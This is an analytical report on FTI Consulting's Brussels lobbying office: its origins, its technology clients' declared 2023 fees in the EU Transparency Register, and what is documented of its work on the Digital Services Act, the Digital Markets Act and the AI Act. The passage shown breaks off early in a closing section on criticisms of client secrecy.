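# FTI Consulting and technology lobbying in the European Union

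## What is FTI Consulting, and what does its Brussels office do?

FTI Consulting is a US business advisory firm with about 8,100 employees in 32 countries. Most of its specialists work on corporate restructuring, financial investigations, economic analysis and evidence for litigation. The Brussels office, by contrast, is a lobby consultancy. Clients pay it to follow EU policy, advise them on it and put their case to officials and politicians. The office has roughly 100 staff, and its clients include technology companies.

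### From courtroom evidence to lobbying

The firm began in 1982 as Forensic Technologies International in Annapolis, Maryland. Its founders, Dan Luczak and Joseph Reynolds, built computer models that helped jurors follow technical evidence, according to FTI Consulting's *History* page. The firm sold shares to the public in 1996 and took its present name in 1998. It then expanded into related fields by buying other businesses, including PricewaterhouseCoopers' business recovery practice in 2002 and the economic consultancy Lexecon in 2003. In 2006 it bought Financial Dynamics (FD), an international communications group, and used it to launch its Strategic Communications segment.

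The lobbying office began as a separate firm, Blueprint Partners. *FTI's Julia Harrison to Receive Individual Achievement SABRE Award*, in the trade publication The Holmes Report, recounts that Harrison moved to Brussels in 1989 to set up an office for the public relations firm Fleishman Hillard. She left in 2002 and founded Blueprint with Louise Harvey and Sue Couldery. Blueprint opened in 2003 and joined FD in March 2008. The office gave the March 2008 date in its EU lobby register entry, which is preserved in *FTI Consulting Belgium* on LobbyFacts, a website that republishes current and past register entries. In a press release about Harrison's promotion, FTI Consulting (2019) wrote that FD joined FTI after the Blueprint deal. The company timeline contradicts this, and if the timeline is right, FTI already owned FD when Blueprint joined.

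Strategic Communications is a small part of the firm. FTI Consulting (2026) reported segment revenue of $378.5 million for 2025, out of $3.789 billion for the whole group. FTI Consulting's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to the US securities regulator, also gives the segment's share as 10%. The segment had 907 fee-earning staff in 44 offices. They handle corporate reputation and financial communications as well as lobbying, so the segment's revenue does not show the size of the Brussels lobbying business.

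### The office today

Hans Hack has run the Brussels office since Harrison moved to a global role in December 2019. In Best in Brussels' *About FTI Consulting* (2026), an entry in a consultancy directory written to attract clients, the firm says it has more than 100 consultants in Brussels, up from 75 in Best in Brussels' *About FTI Consulting* (2019). It says it recruits from politics and government, law firms, banks, journalism, multinationals and NGOs. It lists its specialisms as finance, chemicals, competition, digital services and technology hardware, healthcare, sustainability, energy, and aerospace and defence.

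A technology, media and telecoms team handles the digital work. FTI Consulting advertised for a *Director* on that team to run several client accounts, win new ones and advise clients "in Brussels and in national capitals". It considered knowledge of AI, data, cybersecurity, media and platform policy an advantage. The advertisement names no clients.

### What a client buys

The work usually starts with monitoring a file, which in Brussels usage means a single law or policy proposal. Somebody has to read the committee agendas, sit through the hearings and notice when a new draft is circulating. At FTI much of this falls to junior staff. The duties in FTI Consulting's *Intern* advertisement begin with following institutional and regulatory developments "for client files" and drafting reports on them. Monitoring is also the service that companies most clearly prefer to buy in. When FTI surveyed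 73 heads of public affairs in the summer of 2025 for FTI Consulting's *Risks and priorities in Public Affairs* (2025), 61% outsourced it. (FTI found the respondents through its own worldwide network, so the figure describes buyers of such services in general and not the clients of the Brussels office.)

Next, the consultant works out which Commission unit is drafting the text, which member of Parliament will lead on it and which governments are undecided, and then ranks these people by influence and by how open they are likely to be to the client's case. Respondents to the survey also used consultants for this. FTI Consulting describes its intelligence work as "ears and eyes on the ground" on its *Belgium* page.

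The consultant then helps the client turn a commercial worry into a document a policymaker can use. This may be a position paper of a few pages, a reply to a public consultation, or an amendment, which gives replacement wording for a particular article and a short justification. Brussels consultancies routinely draft amendments, though FTI does not list this among its Brussels services, where the nearest items are "Advocacy & Campaigns" and "Strategic Research". FTI does offer to develop "quantifiable data" for clients and, unlike most lobby consultancies, can call on economists elsewhere in its group.

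Consultants then arrange meetings. A consultant may only brief the client, who does the talking, or may also attend. FTI promises to prepare clients to "engage the right people at the right time with the right message". FTI Consulting's *Senior Consultant* advertisement for the competition, litigation and trade team gives the most detailed list of duties. Recruits to the team build relationships with officials, law firms and other interested groups, watch for upcoming legal changes, and tell clients about opportunities to engage. Experience in an EU institution or a national civil service is an advantage.

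Officials can easily dismiss a company that asks for an exemption on its own, so consultancies also look for allies through trade associations or campaigns set up for the purpose. FTI's best-described work of this kind was outside technology. PRovoke Media's *Public Affairs Consultancies of the Year* credited the Brussels office with a multilingual campaign across Europe for Shale Gas Europe, and with work to build support for the Trans Adriatic Pipeline. The office also sells political and crisis communications, so the people who write a client's briefing for officials can pitch its story to journalists.

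In the FTI survey, 84% of respondents agreed that the impact of public affairs work is difficult to track and quantify, and fewer than one in ten used consultants to help measure it.

### How an EU law passes, and where a consultancy can act

Three digital laws matter most for FTI's technology clients. The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how online platforms handle illegal content, advertising and systemic risks. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets conduct rules for the largest platforms, known as "gatekeepers". The AI Act regulates artificial intelligence systems according to the risks they pose. The Commission proposed the DSA and DMA in December 2020 and the AI Act in April 2021. Parliament and Council adopted the first two in 2022 and the AI Act in 2024, using the same procedure for all three.

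The Commission, the EU's executive, has a near-monopoly on proposing laws. One of its departments collects evidence, runs a public consultation and writes an impact assessment. Other departments and the cabinets (each Commissioner's personal staff) then comment, before the Commissioners adopt the proposal together. Many lobbyists regard this stage as the best time to act, because anyone who wants to change the proposal later has to find a majority. A consultancy can write the client's consultation reply, supply figures for the impact assessment and ask for meetings with the drafting unit or a cabinet.

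The proposal then goes to Parliament and to the Council, which represents the national governments, and both work on it in parallel. In Parliament, a committee appoints a rapporteur to steer the text, and the other political groups name "shadow" rapporteurs to negotiate with the rapporteur. Committee members table amendments, sometimes thousands, and vote on them. The full Parliament can then confirm or change the result. This stage is the most open to consultancies, because any committee member can table a client's wording and the assistants who prepare the amendments are usually short of time.

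The Council is harder to reach. National diplomats go through the text in working parties, ambassadors settle most of what remains, and ministers decide the rest. A qualified majority normally requires 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population. The diplomats take instructions from their ministries at home, so it may be more useful for a lobbyist to meet officials in Berlin or Paris. FTI's advertisement mentions "national capitals", and the firm has offices in Germany, France, Italy, Spain and several other member states.

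Once Parliament and Council each have a position, their negotiators meet the Commission in closed sessions called trilogues and settle a common text. Few people attend and drafts are usually not public, so a consultant is useful at this point for knowing what is being negotiated and for getting a short, precise request to one of the negotiators. Parliament and Council then vote on the agreed text.

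Lobbying continues after a law passes, because the Commission still has to write guidelines and secondary rules, and standards bodies work out technical detail. The Commission can also propose amending a law, as it did with the AI Act in November 2025 through the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws.

### The Transparency Register

The Transparency Register is the EU's public database of lobbyists. Its present rules come from a 2021 agreement between Parliament, Council and Commission (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021), which Parliament approved by 645 votes to 5 (HowTheyVote.eu, *Interinstitutional agreement on mandatory transparency register*). Each institution agreed to adopt internal decisions making registration a "necessary precondition" for certain kinds of lobbying. FTI's Belgium page still describes the office as a "voluntary registrant", wording that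 fits the older system.

A consultancy on the register must name the clients it lobbies for, place each client's annual payment in a revenue bracket, list the files it works on, declare its lobbyists and accept a code of conduct. In FTI's entry as of April 2024, the office declared 89 lobbyists, of whom 60 spent three-quarters of their time on lobbying, nine spent half and 20 spent a quarter, equivalent to 54.5 full-time posts. The files it listed included the AI Act, the DSA, toy safety, chemicals labelling and instant payments.

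Client companies must also disclose every consultancy and law firm they hire and what each one costs. ALTER-EU, a coalition that campaigns for stricter lobbying rules, welcomed this requirement. In principle, an outsider can now compare what the client and the firm each declare about the same contract.

The rules cover work intended to influence EU policy, whether face to face or indirectly through campaigns, papers and events. They do not cover representing a client in legal proceedings or advising on how to comply with existing law, a sizeable exclusion for FTI given its other lines of business. Whether they cover a contract for monitoring alone depends on what the monitoring is for.

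The rules are enforced mainly by restricting lobbyists' access to officials. Commissioners, their cabinets and all Commission staff with management functions may meet only registered lobbyists and must publish minutes within two weeks, according to a presentation by the Secretariat of the Transparency Register (2025). In 2021 Parliament regretted that the agreement covered only the most senior staff and asked for a rule that extended down to heads of unit, according to Parltrack, a site that follows EU procedures. The Commission has since met most of that request. It only strongly recommends that staff below management level check whether a visitor is registered. Parliament gives long-term access badges only to registered lobbyists, and its members must publish their scheduled meetings with them. The rules are weakest for the Council. The member states' Permanent Representations, their embassies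 to the EU, take part in a voluntary scheme, and none of these conditions applies to meetings in national ministries.

The register's secretariat, a joint team from the three institutions, checks entries and investigates complaints. It can remove a lobbyist and block re-registration for up to two years, but it cannot impose fines. ALTER-EU's main objection in 2021 was that the system still relied on incentives rather than a law. The incentive is real for a consultancy, though, because a firm that cannot get its clients meetings with senior Commission officials has much less to sell.

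### The watchdogs

Much of the published criticism of technology lobbying in Brussels comes from two campaign groups that often work together. Corporate Europe Observatory, founded in 1997, aims to expose and reduce corporate influence on EU policy and gets most of its money from foundation grants. LobbyControl, a German association founded in 2005, campaigns for lobbying transparency and stricter limits on lobbyists, and relies largely on donations and members' contributions. Both belong to ALTER-EU, and together they run LobbyFacts.

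A typical study of theirs covers register entries that declared at least €1 million a year in lobbying spending. Companies and trade associations that met this threshold spent nearly €382 million in 2025, 50% more than in 2020, according to The Brussels Times' *Large companies spent over €380 million on EU lobbying in 2025*. The total covers big spenders in every industry and does not measure FTI's business. The two groups want tighter rules and choose and frame their findings with that in mind, but the figures come from the lobbyists' own declarations, which anyone can look up in the register.

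## Which technology companies pay FTI, and how much?

Amazon, TikTok, Google, Waymo and Meta together paid FTI's Brussels office between €1.1 million and €1.55 million for lobbying in 2023. That is about an eighth of the lobbying revenue the office declared for the year. The amounts come from FTI's Transparency Register entry, as LobbyFacts copied it in April 2024. The entry gives each client's payment as a range, so the exact fees are not public.

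| Technology client | Declared payment, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | €400,000 to €499,999 |
| TikTok | €400,000 to €499,999 |
| Google | €200,000 to €299,999 |
| Allegro (Polish online marketplace) | €200,000 to €299,999 |
| Waymo (driverless cars, owned by Google's parent Alphabet) | €100,000 to €199,999 |
| Shopify (software for online shops) | €100,000 to €199,999 |
| ASML (machines for making chips) | €100,000 to €199,999 |
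| Meta | €25,000 to €49,999 |
| Improbable (virtual worlds) | €25,000 to €49,999 |
| Uber | €10,000 to €24,999 |

Apple and Microsoft were not clients. Technology companies may also hire FTI for work outside technology law. For example, the only subject listed for Uber is "sustainability policy".

By April 2024 FTI had also listed its clients for that year, without amounts because the year wasn't over. The list still included Amazon, Google, TikTok and Waymo, and Nvidia and the chipmaker STMicroelectronics were new. Meta was no longer on it, and Apple and Microsoft were again absent. Any clients that signed up later in the year would not appear on this list.

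As of April 2025, FTI had not disclosed its clients for any year after 2023, according to The Guardian's *Public affairs firms in Europe enable pollution by lobbying for big oil* (2025). Registrants must update their entries at least once a year, so FTI should since have disclosed amounts for 2024 and 2025, which may be quite different. Anyone can look them up under FTI's registration number, 29896393398-67.

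Sources differ on the 2023 figures. The Guardian reported that FTI had taken €300,000 to €399,999 from the oil company ConocoPhillips that year and €50,000 to €99,999 from ExxonMobil. The April 2024 copy of FTI's entry does not list ConocoPhillips and puts ExxonMobil one bracket higher. FTI may have corrected its entry in between. If those were the only changes, they would barely affect the technology share.

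### Technology's share of the lobbying revenue

LobbyFacts gives FTI's total for 2023 as €8.18 million, under the label "lobbying costs". The lower ends of all 89 clients' brackets add up to the same number if the five clients in the lowest bracket (up to €10,000) are counted at €10,000 each. The upper ends add up to about €13.5 million, and the real total is somewhere between the two.

Technology's share has to be calculated using the same end of the brackets for the technology clients and for the total. Dividing the technology clients' upper ends by €8.18 million would overstate the share. The table gives the share using the lower ends and using the upper ends, and each row includes the clients in the rows above it.

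| Clients counted | Using lower ends | Using upper ends |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google and Meta | €625,000 (7.6%) | €850,000 (6.3%) |
| + Waymo | €725,000 (8.9%) | €1.05 million (7.8%) |
| + TikTok | €1.125 million (13.8%) | €1.55 million (11.5%) |
| + Allegro, ASML, Improbable, Shopify and Uber | €1.56 million (19.1%) | €2.33 million (17.3%) |
| + eight cryptocurrency clients | €2.22 million (27.1%) | €3.55 million (26.3%) |

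The true share could fall outside these pairs, because the technology clients might have paid near the top of their brackets while the other clients paid near the bottom, or the reverse. The combined share for Amazon, Google, Meta, Waymo and TikTok could be anywhere from about 9% to about 18%.

Big Tech, counting Waymo as part of Alphabet, probably supplied a little under a tenth of FTI's declared lobbying revenue. Technology's share can reach a quarter only if it includes cryptocurrency, and FTI may have since lost that business. None of its eight cryptocurrency clients from 2023, which included Kraken, Consensys and Uniswap Labs, was on the 2024 client list as it stood in April.

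Financial clients paid FTI more than the large technology companies did. Mastercard paid the most of any client, between €700,000 and €799,999. Mastercard and 18 other payment companies, investment firms, banks, insurers and their associations account for about 27% of the total on either calculation, roughly twice the share of the five large technology clients. Chemours, a chemicals company, and Yara, a fertiliser maker, were in the same bracket as Amazon and TikTok.

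The entry lists the office's 89 declared lobbyists and 64 European Parliament passes only as totals, so it does not show how many people worked for Amazon or TikTok.

### Why the company's turnover is so much larger

FTI Consulting Belgium, the company that runs the Brussels office, had a turnover of €34.4 million in 2023. It had grown quickly, according to its accounts as summarised by the business-data site Companyweb.

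| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover (€ million) | 21.0 | 27.1 | 32.4 | 34.4 |
| Gross margin (€ million) | 8.1 | 11.4 | 13.6 | 14.5 |
| Profit (€ million) | 1.3 | 7.9 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Employees | 71 | 80 | 97 | 109 |

Turnover rose by 63% in three years, but by only 6% in the third. The accounts cover every kind of client and service, so they don't show that technology drove the growth, although the EU was negotiating the DSA, the DMA and most of the AI Act during those years.

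The office seems to have shrunk since. FTI claimed more than 130 consultants in Brussels in BestinBrussels' *FTI Consulting* (2023), and now claims 100 or more. These are round numbers from advertising, and the 2023 figure is higher than the number of employees in that year's accounts. But a decline would fit the wider market. BestinBrussels (2025), the directory's annual guide, reported that the market slowed in 2024 as the EU institutions changed over after the elections, and showed signs of recovery in 2025.

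FTI declared at least €8.18 million, the lowest total the brackets allow, which is 24% of the 2023 turnover. The highest total is 39% of turnover, which still leaves more than €20 million that FTI earned in Belgium and did not declare as lobbying revenue.

Much of that money probably came from work the register does not cover. Besides public affairs, FTI Consulting's *Belgium* page lists corporate reputation campaigns and advice on business transformation, strategy and restructuring. A reputation campaign counts as lobbying only if it is meant to influence EU policy. These other services may well have become more important. Dober and Kurop (2026) report in *The 2026/27 BestinBrussels Guide* that many traditional public affairs budgets in Brussels are shrinking and that large sums are moving to reputation management, competition campaigns and work on corporate deals.

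Turnover also includes money that passes straight through a company. In Belgian accounts, gross margin is roughly what remains of turnover after paying for goods and services from outside. FTI's was €14.5 million, so it spent nearly €20 million on such purchases. The figures don't itemise them, but they could include subcontractors, advertising space, rent and charges from other FTI offices.

Staff time gives a rough check on the range FTI declared. FTI declared lobbyists equivalent to 54.5 full-time posts in April 2024, and the company had 109.3 full-time equivalents in its 2023 accounts, so about half of its working time went on lobbying as the register defines it. Half of the turnover would be about €17 million, which is above the declared range, and half of the gross margin would be about €7 million, which is slightly below it. The range is therefore plausible, but this doesn't prove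 that the declaration is complete, because the accounts don't split revenue by service.

Any register entry warrants some caution. *Deep Pockets, Open Doors*, a study by the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU (Kergueno, Aiossa and colleagues, 2021), reports that the register's secretariat carried out 4,559 quality checks in 2019 and found only 53.6% of the results satisfactory. *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (LobbyControl, 2026) reports that, after a 2025 complaint from LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, the secretariat concluded that nine corporate lobbies had substantially under-reported their spending. One of them, Yara, was a large FTI client in 2023. It raised the budget in its own entry by €600,000, but the correction did not concern FTI's declaration.

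The same report shows that a client's entry can contradict a consultancy's. Danone declared paying Acumen Public Affairs, a rival of FTI, €50,000 to €99,999 in 2025, but Acumen's entry for the same period does not mention Danone. The report raises no such problem with FTI.

### Is FTI a "top spender"?

The Good Lobby (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on lobbying, called FTI, Burson and Rud Pedersen "top-ten lobby spenders" in a press release about consultancies that work for fossil fuel companies. The description is misleading because clients pay this money to the consultancies. The wording probably comes from LobbyFacts, which uses the heading "lobbying costs" for both a company's budget and a consultancy's fees.

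Amazon's payment to FTI counts as both lobbying spending by Amazon and revenue for FTI, so a ranking that included both consultancies and their clients would count it twice. LobbyControl leaves consultancies and law firms out of its ranking of the biggest spenders for this reason. If FTI were included, its €8.18 million would place it between Apple, which declares €8 million a year, and Amazon, which declares €9 million, even though that money comes from other companies.

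"One of the top-earning lobby consultancies" would be fair. FTI's place among them depends on what is counted:

- **Turnover.** BestinBrussels sets FTI's €34.4 million in 2023 beside €20.7 million for FleishmanHillard, making FTI about two-thirds larger. FleishmanHillard had grown faster, by 86% since 2020. The guide picks out these two firms as examples and does not rank the whole market. Ellwood Atfield's *The leading Brussels PA agencies*, an older list by a recruitment firm, named FTI, Burson-Marsteller (now Burson) and FleishmanHillard as the top three by revenue.
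- **Declared lobbying revenue.** The Good Lobby's "top ten" rests on register data. According to The Good Lobby's *Methodology* (2025), it downloaded the main data set in January 2024, probably before FTI had filed its figures for 2023. It also used the middle of each bracket where LobbyFacts uses the lower end. For FTI in 2023, the midpoints come to about €10.8 million.
- **Revenue from technology clients.** None of these rankings measures it. One would have to add up the technology clients' brackets for every large consultancy, as above for FTI. A rival with a smaller turnover could easily come out ahead.

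The Good Lobby's *The Decarb Initiative* ranks firms in this way only for the fossil fuel industry, so a firm's position there gives no information about its technology clients.

Mergers have also made the older comparisons less useful. Burson has absorbed Hill and Knowlton, and the merger of the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic is affecting FleishmanHillard and Weber Shandwick in Brussels, as Dober and Kurop note. FTI may no longer be ahead of FleishmanHillard, as it was in 2023.

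### FTI beside the technology industry's own budgets

Technology companies spend €151 million a year on EU lobbying, up from €113 million in 2023, according to an analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl from October 2025 that Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* summarises. The payments that FTI declared from Amazon, TikTok, Google, Waymo and Meta for 2023 equal between 1.0% and 1.4% of the €113 million. (The June 2026 ranking has a lower technology total, €73 million, because it includes only the 23 companies and associations that declare at least €1 million each.)

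Most of the money therefore goes elsewhere. Kergueno and colleagues studied how Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft divide their lobbying effort, and found that Google declared €5.75 million a year, more than any other company in Brussels and 360% more than in December 2014. Apple's budget had grown from €400,000 to €2 million over six years. The five companies also worked through industry associations, think-tanks and consultancies, and between them declared membership of 66 organisations. Like LobbyFacts, the study used the lower end of each bracket, so its totals are also minimums.

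Lobbying budgets have risen a lot since then. By May 2026 Meta declared at least €10 million a year, Amazon €9 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million, according to LobbyControl. Amazon's budget had risen by €7.25 million since 2020. Amazon's 2023 payment to FTI would be about 5% of its current budget, and Meta's would be less than 0.5%.

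## What is documented of FTI's work on the DSA, the DMA and the AI Act?

Technology companies paid FTI's Brussels office to work on the DSA, the DMA and the AI Act in 2023, and the firm met a member of a Commissioner's cabinet about the AI Act that February. Neither FTI's register entry nor the Commission's list of meetings shows what the office argued for. The clearest argument from inside the FTI group is in a 2021 study criticising the DMA. Google commissioned the study from Compass Lexecon, FTI's economics subsidiary.

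### *The Lobby Network*

In August 2021, while Parliament and Council were working on the DSA and the DMA, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published *The Lobby Network* (Bank, Duffy et al., 2021). The study counted 612 companies, groups and associations that lobbied on EU digital policy, and put their combined spending at more than €97 million a year. The researchers started from 1,277 organisations that had registered an interest in the digital economy, kept those that sell digital technology or services, and then added firms from a Forbes list and members of the main trade associations.

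The study leaves out consultancies unless they specialise in the digital economy, so the €97 million does not include FTI's revenue. Bank and colleagues warn that the declared figures often omit lobbying of national governments.

In a short passage on consultancies, the study counts 98 that had a Brussels office and had met senior people at the Commission, so firms that stay in the background are missing. Of the 98, 14 worked for the ten technology companies that spent the most on lobbying. Google, Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft and Qualcomm hired the most consultancies in 2019 and 2020, and the study names FleishmanHillard, EU Strategy and FTI as examples of the firms they used. It does not specify which of the six hired FTI, for how much or for what.

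The passage has more detail on other firms. Google spent €1.28 million on 12 consultancies. Afore Consulting and Flint Europe each worked for four of the five Big Tech companies, and those contracts brought in half of Flint's lobbying revenue. Big Tech accounted for a much smaller share of FTI's in 2023, a little under a tenth.

Bank and colleagues searched the Commission's published meetings since late 2019 for the DSA, the DMA and related terms, and found 271 meetings, only six of them with consultancies. Companies and their associations had 202, and NGOs, consumer groups and trade unions had 52. LobbyFacts lists no FTI meetings on these subjects in that period, so FTI was probably not involved in any of the six.

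Six out of 271 is about 2%, but this understates what consultancies did. The Commission published only meetings with Commissioners, their cabinets and directors-general, and a consultant may deal mainly with the lower-ranking officials who draft the text. The count also leaves out Parliament and national governments. And a company may go to a meeting alone after a consultant has briefed it, and that meeting counts only as the company's. FTI describes a similar arrangement in Germany, where clients do the lobbying themselves in most cases, according to the German company's entry in the national lobby register (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026).

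### What the 2023 declaration lists

FTI's Transparency Register entry is more specific than the watchdogs' study, because it gives the files on which each client hired the firm. These are the technology clients' files for 2023:

| Client | AI Act | DSA | DMA | Other files listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | – | – | Product safety, platform work, data transfers to the US, AI liability |
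| TikTok | Yes | Yes | Yes | Data protection |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | – | Child sexual abuse material online |
| Waymo | Yes | – | – | AI liability, product liability, Data Act, machinery, vehicle approval |
| Improbable | Yes | – | – | Virtual worlds |
| Shopify | – | Yes | – | Product safety, product liability, Data Act |
| Allegro | – | Yes | – | Product safety, product liability, platform work, Data Act |
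| Google | – | – | – | Energy efficiency, renewable energy, right to repair, codes on disinformation and hate speech |

ASML and Uber listed none of the three laws. ASML's files were trade and the European Chips Act.

When the register lists a file for a client, the client paid FTI for work on that file that the register counts as lobbying. That work could range from tracking amendments for a position paper to meeting a Commissioner's cabinet. The entry doesn't divide the fee between files, and Amazon's single payment covered at least five. It also doesn't record whether the client wanted a clause made stricter, weaker or clearer, or whether the clause changed.

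A law's absence from a client's entry is even weaker evidence, because several of the longer entries, including those of Amazon, TikTok and Waymo, break off in the middle of a law's title. FTI may therefore have worked for Amazon on the DSA even though the entry doesn't list it. Google's entry ends with a complete title, which makes it more likely that FTI had no Google contract for the three laws that year, and Google had many other consultancies to choose from.

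### The DSA

Six clients listed the DSA in 2023: TikTok, Meta, Shopify, Allegro, the media company Paramount and a cryptocurrency association, the Digital Currencies Governance Group. Parliament and Council had adopted the law in October 2022, so it was too late to change the wording. Clients could still lobby the Commission, which was deciding which platforms counted as "very large", a status that brings the heaviest duties, and member states, which were choosing their national regulators.

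There is less evidence for the years when the DSA was still being negotiated. The register entry has a general list of files that the office works on, separate from the client list. The general list still describes the DSA as a "proposal", so FTI probably added that item before the law was adopted. The list doesn't connect any file with a client.

The two codes in Google's entry, the code of practice on disinformation and the code of conduct on hate speech, are also closely related to the DSA. Both began as voluntary commitments by platforms, and the EU brought them into the DSA's framework in 2025. So Google paid FTI for work on how platforms handle harmful content, even though its entry does not mention the DSA.

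LobbyFacts lists 81 meetings between FTI and the top level of the Commission from November 2014 to April 2024. None has the DSA or the DMA as its stated subject, and about half concern finance. At one of them, on 14 December 2020, the day before the Commission presented both proposals, Vice-President Věra Jourová and a member of her cabinet met FTI about "EDAP", presumably the European Democracy Action Plan, which dealt with disinformation and political advertising. The record doesn't identify a client, so the client may or may not have been a technology company.

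### The DMA

Only three of the 89 clients listed the DMA in 2023: TikTok, the Digital Currencies Governance Group and the European FinTech Association. The office's general list of files does not include it. TikTok had an obvious reason to pay for advice on the DMA, because the Commission named its owner, ByteDance, as a gatekeeper in September 2023. ByteDance challenged the decision in court, but the register does not cover litigation, so TikTok's declared payment should not include work on the case.

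Compass Lexecon did the visible work while the DMA was under negotiation. Bank and colleagues report that it helped organise a panel on the proposal in April 2021, with a speaker from the Commission's competition department. In May it published the study that Google had commissioned. The next day one of its speakers presented the criticism at an event that Google sponsored at the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. An MEP and a Portuguese member of the Council working party examining the proposal also took part.

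The study's title called the DMA a return to a "form-based" approach, meaning rules that ban a type of conduct regardless of its effect in each case. Technology companies were making a similar argument. Google had told the Commission in October 2020 that it opposed "overly prescriptive obligations", which it said would soon be out of date. Facebook told the Irish government that automatic rules for all companies would have damaging consequences. Bank and colleagues reply that case-by-case assessment would defeat the purpose of the law, which was to set standards of behaviour in advance. The Commission wanted fixed rules largely because competition cases against the same companies had taken years.

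This is evidence that a company owned by FTI worked for Google against a central feature of the DMA. But Compass Lexecon is an economic consultancy and a separate business from FTI's Brussels lobbying office, and Bank and colleagues don't report that the office had any part in the study. It is accurate to say that an FTI subsidiary published a Google-funded study criticising the DMA, but the evidence doesn't show that FTI lobbied against the DMA for Google, at least if "FTI" means the lobby consultancy.

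### The AI Act

FTI's work on the AI Act is the best documented of the three, partly because the firm's 2023 declaration covers the decisive year of the negotiations. Parliament settled its position in June 2023 and reached a deal with the Council that December.

Fourteen clients listed it. Besides Amazon, TikTok, Meta, Waymo and Improbable, they were:

- General Motors
- Zurich Insurance
- UnitedHealth, a US health insurer and healthcare company
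- Flatiron Health, a cancer data company owned by Roche
- Paramount
- EuroCommerce, the retailers' association
- the European FinTech Association
- the Digital Currencies Governance Group
- the Web 3.0 Technologies Foundation

These clients cannot all have wanted the same thing. The Act treats AI that sets prices or assesses risk for life and health insurance as high-risk, which matters to Zurich but not to TikTok. It leaves most of the detail on AI in cars to the vehicle approval rules, which Waymo also listed. Only three of the fourteen clients, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet's Waymo, belong to Big Tech, so it would be wrong to count them all as Big Tech lobbying on the AI Act.

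FTI met twice to discuss AI with Werner Stengg, who handled digital policy in the cabinet of Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for digital affairs. The subject was "AI and the data economy" on 7 November 2022 and "AI Act" on 2 February 2023. By the second meeting, the Council had agreed its position on the Act and Parliament was still working on one.

LobbyFacts has a field for other lobbyists at each meeting, and it is blank for both, so the clients are unknown. The fourteen names above are at best candidates for the February meeting. The client may not have been a technology company, since FTI also met Stengg on 17 November 2022 about digital financial services. The Commission may hold minutes or emails that name the client, and anyone can request them under the EU's rules on access to documents.

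Meetings with Stengg were common. Bank and colleagues found that he and Filomena Chirico, a colleague in another cabinet, had held 158 of the 271 meetings on the DSA and the DMA. Lobbyists of every kind went to see him because he was responsible for the subject.

The 81 meetings include none with members of Parliament, which publishes its members' meetings separately. Until late 2023, only members with a formal role on a file, such as rapporteurs and committee chairs, had to publish theirs. Even a complete search of those records would therefore miss many conversations with ordinary committee members, who could also propose amendments to the AI Act.

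Amazon and Meta both paid FTI for work on the AI Act in 2023, but they later took different positions on the Act's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act's rules for models such as those behind chatbots. Amazon signed it, while Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law.

TikTok and Meta shared an interest in how the AI Act treated recommender systems, which choose what each user sees. Parliament's position of June 2023 would have classed those of the largest social media platforms as high-risk AI, but the final law did not. FTI was working on the AI Act for both companies at the time, though the register doesn't show that either asked it to work on this clause. The clause's removal may also have had other causes, since the Council's position had never included it and the companies'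 own lobbyists and trade associations were active as well.

Parliament and Council adopted the AI Act in 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, sets strict duties for high-risk systems and adds separate rules for general-purpose models. By October 2025 companies and governments were debating whether to pause it. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission said it was not considering a pause, although its coming package might ease the burden on companies. That package, the Digital Omnibus, proposed delaying the high-risk rules, and the EU amended the Act in 2026 to delay them.

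FTI's German company also worked on the AI Act, for Nvidia. It was to arrange meetings with federal officials and members of the Bundestag about the rules for developing and using AI in Germany, according to its register entry as of April 2025 (Lobbyregister, 2025). The entry lists the "EU AI Act" alongside Germany's AI strategy, its energy efficiency law and a plan for training semiconductor workers. It records no payment from Nvidia for 2023, which is consistent with the Brussels client list, where Nvidia was new in 2024.

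The German register requires more detail than the EU one, and FTI's entry sometimes includes an argument. By June 2026, FTI was arguing there that Germany should stop judging data centres mainly by power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a centre's total energy use to the energy its computers use, and should take account of how much computing the energy produces. That measure would favour makers of efficient chips. In April 2025, FTI had listed the energy efficiency law under Nvidia's contract. For the AI Act, however, the 2026 entry lists only "German implementation" of the regulation.

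In its Lobbyregister entry of June 2026, FTI no longer listed Nvidia as a client and did not link any of its 24 remaining contracts to the AI Act. Amazon's cloud business was still a client, but for energy policy. ASML was paying for help with export controls and foreign policy.

Technology companies declared 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of Parliament in the first half of 2025, often about AI rules and the code of practice, according to an analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, as summarised by Digital Watch. The analysis also estimates that the number of full-time technology lobbyists in Brussels rose from 699 in 2023 to 890. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of corporate power, puts the five Big Tech companies' EU lobbying spending at more than €35 million in 2025 and accuses the companies of trying to derail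 or weaken digital laws.

These totals cover the whole industry, so they cannot show whether FTI worked on the code or the Omnibus. FTI's declarations for 2025 and 2026 should list the Omnibus if a client paid the Brussels office to lobby on it.

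## What are the criticisms, and how far does the evidence bear them out?

Critics of lobby consultancies say they conceal whom they speak for, hire former officials and politicians for their contacts, and run campaigns that pass for independent ones. There is strong evidence that FTI has run such campaigns, but they promoted oil and gas in the United States. The evidence on technology policy in Brussels is much weaker. FTI discloses who its clients there are but not what they want, and its best-documented recruit from an EU institution was hired to advise on finance.

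### Client secrecy

FTI discloses its Brussels client list, but outsiders can't find out the exact fees, what each client wanted changed, whom FTI represented at a particular meeting, or anything about work the register doesn't cover.

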